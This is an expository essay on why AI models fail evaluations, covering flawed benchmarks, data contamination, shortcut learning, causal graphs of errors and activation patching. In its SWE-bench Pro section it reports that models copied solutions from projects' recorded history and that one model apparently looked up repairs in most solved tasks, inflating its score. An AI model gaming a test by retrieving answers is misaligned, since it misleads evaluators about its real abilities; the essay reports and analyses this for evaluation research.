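The model works the same way at every length, even though the second row looks like a collapse. Raju and Netrapalli report that their formula fitted the results on nearly all of eight tasks, whereas a constant chance of a slip did not fit well. A good fit with two adjustable numbers doesn't prove that attention is the source of the errors, since other causes could produce a similar curve. The formula failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fitted only after they made the model follow a fixed procedure.

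Their explanation is compatible with a check by Shojaee and colleagues, who made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable next token. The model then failed at 8 disks, where it had solved 18.2% of the puzzles with the usual random sampling. Random sampling therefore did not cause the collapse, but turning it off would not remove small errors inside the network.

*LEAD* (2026) describes a condition in which the model receives the best strategy and writes down every move and the resulting position. An investigator can then tell a badly chosen move from one whose result the model got wrong. In another condition, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move. If it gets a move right in isolation but wrong in a long run, the length of the run causes the error.

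The answer therefore depends on the puzzle. The zeros for River Crossing with six or more pairs were the fault of the test. In Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, the models really did fail to carry out a long procedure exactly, though they mostly knew the procedure. Shojaee and colleagues count this as a limit of reasoning and object to letting models use programs, as a teacher might object to calculators in an exam. Someone who wants to know whether a model can solve the puzzle with a computer is counting the computer as part of the system, and can accept the same results.

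### Correct programs that fail

In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair faults in real software, and automatic tests check whether the repairs work. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each. They found that 59.4% of the audited problems had flaws in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the program and so rejected many repairs that worked.

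The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited problems, which OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Because a faulty test can make a model fail, a sample of failures will contain a higher share of faulty tests than the benchmark as a whole. The audit establishes faults in about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. It did not cover the other 362, some of which may have tests that are too lenient and accept bad repairs. Studying failures will not reveal those faults.

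The selected sample does help interpret the errors of the best models. If a model solves everything except those 82 problems, it scores 83.6%, and all its recorded errors involve faulty problems. Much of the best models' apparent remaining lack of skill could therefore come from the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but by July 2026 it had withdrawn that advice as well. The benchmark has 731 public tasks, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* checks the whole set and finds 15% to 24% unsolvable, sometimes because the tests require part of the program to have a name that the task never mentions. The two estimates may differ because "broken" covers more than "unsolvable". Unlike the 59.4%, both can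 be read as shares of the whole benchmark.

A model could still pass a test that requires an unmentioned name if it had seen the original repair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports an experiment by Cursor, which makes programming tools. Cursor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the repair in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted web access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

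These figures are second-hand, but they show why the intervention was needed. Looked-up solutions made up 55 points of the original score, but closing off the sources lowered it by only 14, so the model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking. If 30% of the tasks were unsolvable without inside information, a model without that information could not score above 70%. The original 87.1% is far above that limit and the later 73.0% is close to it, which suggests the model had passed many faulty tasks by copying.

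### Errors that contamination hides

Looking up an answer during a test leaves a record, but contamination happens during training, and investigators often can't see the training data. Shojaee and colleagues noticed an indirect sign of contamination in scores on AIME, an American mathematics contest. Models did worse on the 2025 edition than on the 2024 edition, while people did better. If the newer questions were no harder, the models may have seen the older ones in training.

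Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, distinguish two ways to measure the effect. The causal way is to train models with and without the test questions and compare their scores. This is expensive, and one study that did it from scratch used very small models. The cheaper way is to search the training data for passages that also occur in the test, and calculate

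estimated gain = score on all questions − score on questions with no match

Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions have a match, and a model gets 90% of these right and 70% of the others. Its overall score is 74%, so the estimated gain is 4 points. This is only a correlation, because nobody decided at random which questions would leak. Well-known questions are copied more often and may also be easier:

leaked ← well known → answered correctly

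If a similar model that had never seen the 200 questions also got 90% of them right, the leak would have added nothing.

The estimate can also be much too low. Suppose the search misses 300 leaked questions, on which the model also scores 90%. The model's score on the 500 questions it hasn't seen must then be 58%, and the true gap is 16 points. Singh and colleagues compared search methods on 13 benchmarks and seven older models, and concluded that many developers had underestimated contamination for this reason. They preferred methods that gave a larger estimated gain. That is sensible if the gain comes from leaks, but it would also favour a method that happens to pick out easy questions.

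A computer program can produce any number of new questions, but models may be able to answer them using shortcuts. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examines CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about causal graphs, adjustment and counterfactuals. Recent models often score above 90% on it, but its question templates contain shortcuts. Many questions give two probabilities and ask whether an intervention would raise the chance of an outcome. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, even when a proper solution would require the graph. A simple classifier that used only superficial features of the text scored 87%.

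When Clarke and colleagues deleted the graph, the background conditions or both, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the models use shortcuts, since comparing the two numbers is also the best that a careful reasoner could do without a graph. The models also stayed 11 to 21 points above chance when numbers required for a solution were missing, which is stronger evidence of shortcuts. That margin can't come from the calculation that the test is supposed to measure, though some of it may come from general knowledge of the questions' subjects.

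### When blaming the test is only an excuse

A model's defenders can blame almost any failure on the test, because every task makes some demand they could call extra. Such an explanation is informative only if it makes a prediction that could turn out false. If a fault in the test caused the errors, correcting that fault alone should remove them. The evidence supported Lawsen's claim about River Crossing by this standard, at least with Gemini. It went against his claim about length, because the first mistakes came early and shorter requests didn't help. The suggestion that models choose to stop is harder to test, since it could explain a break at any point, but it still implies that telling a model to finish the list should help.

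For the programming benchmarks, engineers could correct the tests and rerun them on the stored repairs. If most of the rejected repairs then passed, the old tests were at fault. The engineers should include some repairs they know to be wrong, because a corrected test that accepts those has only become more lenient. Reviewers should also examine both problems that models failed and problems they solved, without being told which are which. People who look for faults only in failed problems will usually find some, and the share of solved problems in which reviewers report faults would show how much to discount the share for failed ones.

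The test may also be at fault when a low score seems to confirm a missing ability. Clarke and colleagues found that leading models score between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, a separate set of yes-or-no questions about counterfactuals. Models that can't do the task would score about 50%, but so would perfect ones if the answer key were random. The key can't be random, because the simple classifier, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79.1% on CounterBench. The wording or answer format might still be at fault, which could be tested by asking the same questions in CLADDER's style.

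## How far can the causal graph of an error be trusted?

People usually draw a causal graph from what they know about how the data was produced, then assume in their calculations that the graph is correct. If it is wrong, even a careful calculation can lead to the wrong repair.

### Opposite graphs for the same data

Jones and colleagues make the most general objection. They argue that every dataset has opposing causal models that fit it equally well, and that a remedy that is right under one is wrong under the other. They call this "no fair lunch", a play on the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, which show that no method does best on every problem.

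Suppose hospital records show a disease in 30% of group A and 10% of group B, and a network analyzes a scan whose appearance is three times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. The records imply a 56% chance of disease for a patient from A and 25% for a patient from B. If the disease really is more common in A, as Alzheimer's is in older people, the network should give these different answers. But perhaps the true rate is 20% in both groups, and the records differ only because of who gets an appointment. The right answer is then 43% for both patients. Making the network ignore the group would make its answers worse in the first case and better in the second, and we can't tell from the records which case we have.

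The choice of a fairness measure depends on whether the links between group and disease in the causal graph are legitimate. If all of them are, Jones and colleagues recommend measures such as equal error rates among ill patients across groups. If some are unfair, they prefer measures such as demographic parity, which requires the network to give a positive answer equally often in each group.

Doing without a graph doesn't avoid the problem, because a method can still depend on an unstated one. According to Jones and Glocker, anyone who trains a network to discard information about the group implicitly assumes that the training data contain a bias that will be absent in use. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) gives an example from machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular information from a trained model. A lender must stop using applicants' precise location, so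 it retrains its model without that input. The model passes a standard check because changing the location alone doesn't change the prediction. But the model still uses commuting distance, which the lender computes from the location. The check would be adequate only if location affected none of the other inputs.

Mazhar and Galhotra found the same problem in census data. When they retrained an income model without the column for sex, checks of this kind detected no remaining influence of sex. With their own method, they estimated that 94% of the influence remained because another column recorded whether someone was a husband or a wife. That estimate depends on an assumed causal order of the variables, but they state it openly, so readers can dispute it.

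Experiments can often distinguish between causal graphs. If A and B go together, A may cause B, B may cause A, or a hidden common cause may produce both (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026, *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*). Suppose a scheduling program has replaced the pedestrian detector's dispatcher, and nobody knows why it sends cars to highways mostly at night. Engineers can assign the shifts by coin toss and let the program choose the roads. If night cars still go to highways more often, the shift affects the road. If not, the engineers can assign the roads by coin toss and let the program choose the shifts. If highway cars still drive mostly at night, the road affects the shift. If the association disappears in both experiments, a common cause such as the customers' delivery times probably produced it.

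Experiments take time and money, so it matters which ones people choose. Cooper and Velasquez trained a small language model to choose interventions on simulated systems. With 30 variables, the best total prediction error it reached averaged 1.95, compared with 5.80 for random choices. But they gave the model the correct graph, so the experiments only helped to estimate how each variable depended on its causes.

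Some questions need evidence other than experiments. Nobody can assign age at random, but doctors could examine a random sample of each group to learn whether the disease is really more common in A. The lender needs no experiment to know that location affects commuting distance, because its own program computes the distance from the location. An experiment must also change the variable that the graph names. Researchers may not be doing so when they give a language model an answer and treat it as a step the model has solved. No experiment can show whether a link is fair, which was part of the dispute over X-ray networks.

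### Causes that nobody recorded

Adjusting for road type won't help if an unrecorded common cause leaves another backdoor path open. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, propose looking for signs of such causes in the data. They start with images that people have labelled with understandable features, such as fluid around the lungs, and use an algorithm to find a causal graph that connects these features with a network's predictions. The graph can contain three kinds of link to a prediction:

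| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| feature → prediction | The feature is a cause of the prediction |
| feature ↔ prediction | The feature is not a cause, but a hidden common cause affects both |
| feature ∘→ prediction | The feature may be a cause, there may be a hidden common cause, or both |

A third variable can sometimes distinguish the first two. Suppose heart failure causes fluid and has no other connection with a network's pneumonia predictions. If the network responds to the fluid, it will predict pneumonia more often for patients with heart failure, but this difference will disappear among patients with the same amount of fluid. If fluid and the predictions are related only through a hidden cause, fluid is a collider, because both heart failure and the hidden cause affect it. Heart failure will then be unrelated to the predictions across all patients but related to them among patients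 with the same amount of fluid.

The method assumes that if two variables are statistically independent, no arrow connects them in the graph. This assumption can fail when effects cancel. In one of Mazhar and Galhotra's simulations, a feature affected the prediction by +0.53 along one path and −0.50 along another. These effects nearly cancelled, so a search for associations could easily overlook the feature, although the model relied on it heavily.

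When the data can't rule out a hidden cause, the analyst can work out how strong it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. This is called a sensitivity analysis. After adjustment for road type, darkness raises the pedestrian detector's miss rate by 2 percentage points. Suppose nobody recorded whether the camera lens was dirty. If a dirty lens adds d points to the miss rate at any hour, and on each type of road a share p₁ of night frames and p₀ of day frames come from dirty lenses, then

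measured effect of darkness = true effect + d × (p₁ − p₀)

If a dirty lens adds 10 points and affects 30% of night frames but 10% of day frames, the last term is 10 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 2 points. Darkness might then have no effect. If dirty lenses were more common by day, the true effect of darkness would be larger than 2 points.

The conclusion about highways is much safer. They raise the miss rate by 25 points, so a dirty lens that adds 40 points would have to affect, say, 65% of highway frames and 2.5% of city frames to explain the whole difference. A hidden factor that adds less than 25 points couldn't explain all of it even if it were present in every highway frame and absent from every city frame.

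The engineers can use this calculation to decide what to check, but not to determine whether the hidden factor exists. If they inspected some cameras and found that the shares of dirty lenses by day and night differed by no more than 5 percentage points, a lens effect of 10 points could account for at most half a point. Several hidden factors together could still account for more.

Missing combinations in the data cause a different problem. Suppose no car had ever driven in the city at night. The detector's miss rate there could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the adjustment formula gives only a range for the miss rate if every frame were taken at night:

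0.5 × 32% + 0.5 × (0% to 100%) = 16% to 66%

The corresponding daytime rate is 17.5%, so the effect of darkness on the miss rate could be anywhere from a 1.5-point decrease to a 48.5-point increase. An analyst could assume that darkness adds 2 points in the city, as it does on highways, but the city figure would then come from that assumption. Collecting ten times as many frames on the same schedule wouldn't narrow the range, but a few night drives in the city would.

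Rare combinations can be nearly as troublesome. Mazhar and Galhotra simulated two systems and, in 60 models for each, tested whether several methods could detect a feature's remaining influence. Adjustment with the correct graph detected it in 50% of the models for one system but only 2% for the other, where two of the feature's three values occurred in 15 of 240 test cases. Their own method detected it in every model, because it sets the feature's value and reruns the model. They warn, though, that changing one input can produce combinations that are rare in the data, and the recalculated values of the other inputs are then extrapolations.

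### Missing, extra and reversed arrows

Mazhar and Galhotra also measured how much damage a wrong graph does to their method. The method sets a feature z, such as location, to two different values, and each time recalculates the inputs that lie downstream of it in the graph. The estimated influence is the average size of the change in the model's prediction M over n test cases:

I = (1/n) Σ |M(xᵢ with z = z₁) − M(xᵢ with z = z₀)|

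The damage depends on what is wrong with the arrow:

- If the arrow from location to commuting distance is missing, the method keeps the distance fixed and overlooks any influence that passes through it.
- In the lender's example, location and income are related only through a common cause. If someone draws an extra arrow from location to income, the method changes income whenever it changes location. A model that properly uses income will then seem to use location.
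- If someone reverses the arrow between location and distance, the method keeps distance fixed when it tests location. When it tests distance, it wrongly changes location as well. One mistake can therefore hide a real influence and create a false one.

One simulated system has 27 variables and 52 arrows, and the other has 37 variables and 46 arrows. Mazhar and Galhotra deleted the arrow from the unwanted feature to the input through which it had the most influence. The method still detected every model that used the feature, because the influence also travelled along other paths. Adding an arrow from the feature to an input it doesn't affect did more harm, causing false alarms on 93% of the models free of the feature's influence in one system and 80% in the other.

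They conclude that someone who is unsure about an arrow should include it, since a mistaken arrow leads to a review whereas a missed influence does not. That is reasonable for an audit, but less so for an engineer looking for the cause of an error, because a mistaken arrow could lead them to repair the wrong thing.

When Mazhar and Galhotra randomly added, deleted or reversed 5% to 20% of the arrows, the method still ranked the features' influence fairly well. It put at most 11% of feature pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 5% or 6% with the correct graphs. With 20% of the arrows corrupted, the average error in effect sizes roughly doubled, and the method raised false alarms on 27% and 40% of the clean models. Engineers can use such a ranking to decide what to investigate first, but they need reliable effect sizes to judge whether a repair is worth making.

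Even when the arrows in a causal graph are correct, the estimated sizes of the effects can still be wrong. When Mazhar and Galhotra fitted straight lines to curved relationships, the method still ordered models correctly in 29 of 30 comparisons, but its errors in effect size were four to five times as large as with a more flexible fit.

Random mistakes may also be less harmful than the mistakes people make, such as omitting every effect of a factor they consider unimportant. In the test on census data, Mazhar and Galhotra tried 63 graphs, some with a fifth of the arrows missing, and reached the same verdicts with each. But all the graphs kept the same order of variables, and the supposedly clean models were clean only if that order was right, so the test couldn't reveal a mistake in the order.

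Mazhar and Galhotra also describe a statistical test for doubtful arrows. It rejected every false arrow they had added and only 3% of the true ones, but it can't detect a reversed arrow.

When an analyst uses the graph to choose what to adjust for, leaving out the arrow from road type to night leads them to report the raw gap of 17 points instead of the adjusted gap of 2. Getting the arrow's direction wrong also leads them to report one of these figures when the other is correct. But if the graph includes the arrow and road type and night are actually unrelated, adjusting for road type does no harm. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty about the graph, but the analyst can repeat the calculation with each plausible graph and report each result with the assumption behind it.

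### Components that back each other up

A neural network's program specifies exactly which components affect which others, but not which of them matter for a particular behaviour, so researchers intervene on them. A common method is activation patching. For example, a language model should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". Researchers record one component's activity while the model processes "The managers", then substitute it for the same component's activity while the model processes "The manager". They measure how far this shifts the model's preference from "is" to "are".

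Aaron Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that changing one component at a time misses causes that can replace each other. If two children throw rocks at a bottle and either rock would break it, taking away one rock makes no difference. A simple network can behave the same way:

output = min(1, A + B)

If a model outputs 1 when A or B is 1, and 0 otherwise, then when both are 1, setting only one of them to 0 does not change the output. A researcher who tests them separately would conclude that neither matters. Something similar happened with networks that detected COVID-19 in X-rays. After DeGrave and colleagues swapped the marker on a positive image, the networks still classified it as positive because of its other features.

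Components can also act as backups that take over only when another component fails, and researchers have found such backups in language models. Mueller says that removing components one at a time will reveal the main component but not its backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect, since a perfect one would leave the output unchanged and neither component would be detected. An engineer who disables one component to stop an error may therefore find that the error persists, even though that component had been causing it.

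Testing combinations would solve the problem, but a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a group by adding the most useful component at each step. In the simple network above, neither A nor B would stand out as the first component to add, because removing either one alone has no effect.

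He also recommends activating components that are normally inactive. With A and B both at 0, setting A to 1 raises the output to 1, which shows that A is sufficient. Removing a component tests whether it is necessary, and neither A nor B is necessary in this network.

It isn't clear how often this matters. Mueller acknowledges that the effects of components usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. In 2024, he knew of no case in a large language model where several active components were fully redundant in this way. Still, he doesn't accept missing a few causes, because some kinds of behaviour may have more redundancy than others, and researchers would then consistently overlook the same kinds of causes.

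A chain of arrows can also be misleading, because the first variable may not have the effect on the last that the individual arrows suggest. In an example Mueller takes from the philosophical literature, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, darkness makes drivers turn on their headlights, and headlights help a detector find pedestrians, but it doesn't follow that darkness helps the detector. Finding the first variable's effect on the last requires testing it directly.

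Researchers who keep only the components with a clear effect on the final output may not learn how an intermediate step arises. In a small language model that continues numbered lists, researchers had already found a component that promotes the next number, but not what activates it. Mueller measured effects on that component instead of on the model's answer, and found earlier components that detect individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, and then increasing sequences.

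### Is a trained model the kind of thing that has causes?

The doubts above concern which causal claims are true, but philosophers also disagree about whether it makes sense to explain a trained model's outputs causally at all. On the causal view, an explanation identifies something that would have changed the output if it had been different. Anyone with a stored model can easily test this by changing the input and running the model again. The result is a fact about the model and not necessarily about the world it describes. For example, swapping the marker on an X-ray can change a network's diagnosis even though the patient's lungs are the same.

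In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) names Watson and Floridi and an earlier paper of his own as examples of this approach. He now argues that the causal reading is wrong, for two reasons. First, a trained model is a mathematical function that assigns outputs to inputs, and people who ask for an explanation want to understand that function. Second, a model is software that many computers can run, so it isn't identical to what happens in any one of them. Strictly speaking, causes operate only in the computers that run the model.

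Buijsman keeps most of the methods that others call causal. He accepts that a model's output depends on its input, and that the function it computes depends on the training data and procedure. He finds that changes to the input or training data can meet the conditions an influential causal theory sets for interventions, if the word "cause" is left out of those conditions. Researchers can therefore run the same experiments and use the same equations, but should describe the results as dependence.

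This creates a difficulty, because mathematical dependence can run both ways. If a model approves loans above a certain income, the income explains the approval, but one can also infer from an approval that the income was above that level. Buijsman answers that a computer has to process the input before it can produce the output, and the data have to exist before training. He thus relies on the causal order in actual computers to explain why explanations run in only one direction. A defender of the causal view could reply that his account then still depends largely on causation.

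Causal claims about data and training are still mostly defensible. Buijsman gives the example of face recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin, a gap that shrank when the training data became more representative. He says that the function depends on the data, not that the data caused it. But collecting photographs and running a training program are events that happen at particular times, and they cause a company to have a different file on its computers. Buijsman can accept this, since he allows for causes in particular implementations, but he rejects the claim that the data caused the abstract function to be what it is.

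Explanations of errors in deployment change even less. In a clinic, poor lighting affects the photograph, the photograph affects the computer's answer, and the answer affects the treatment. Only the step from photograph to answer involves the trained function, and even there a physical computer does the calculation. Explanations that refer to lamps, referral rules or driving schedules are as causal as any others.

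The distinction between a model and the computer running it matters when the computer malfunctions. Suppose a car's computer overheats and skips some video frames, and the car misses a pedestrian whom the detector would have found. The detector gives the right answer for those frames, so retraining it would be pointless. Buijsman's account clearly separates such cases from errors in the model, because the computer must work properly and the code must have no bugs for the computer's behavior to show what the model would do.

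His view also helps with errors that follow from a mathematical constraint, such as the conflict between measures of fairness when a disease is more common in one group than in another. A causal graph can help explain why the rates of disease differ, but the conflict follows from a theorem. More training data or a better network will not remove it as long as the rates differ and the test makes mistakes.
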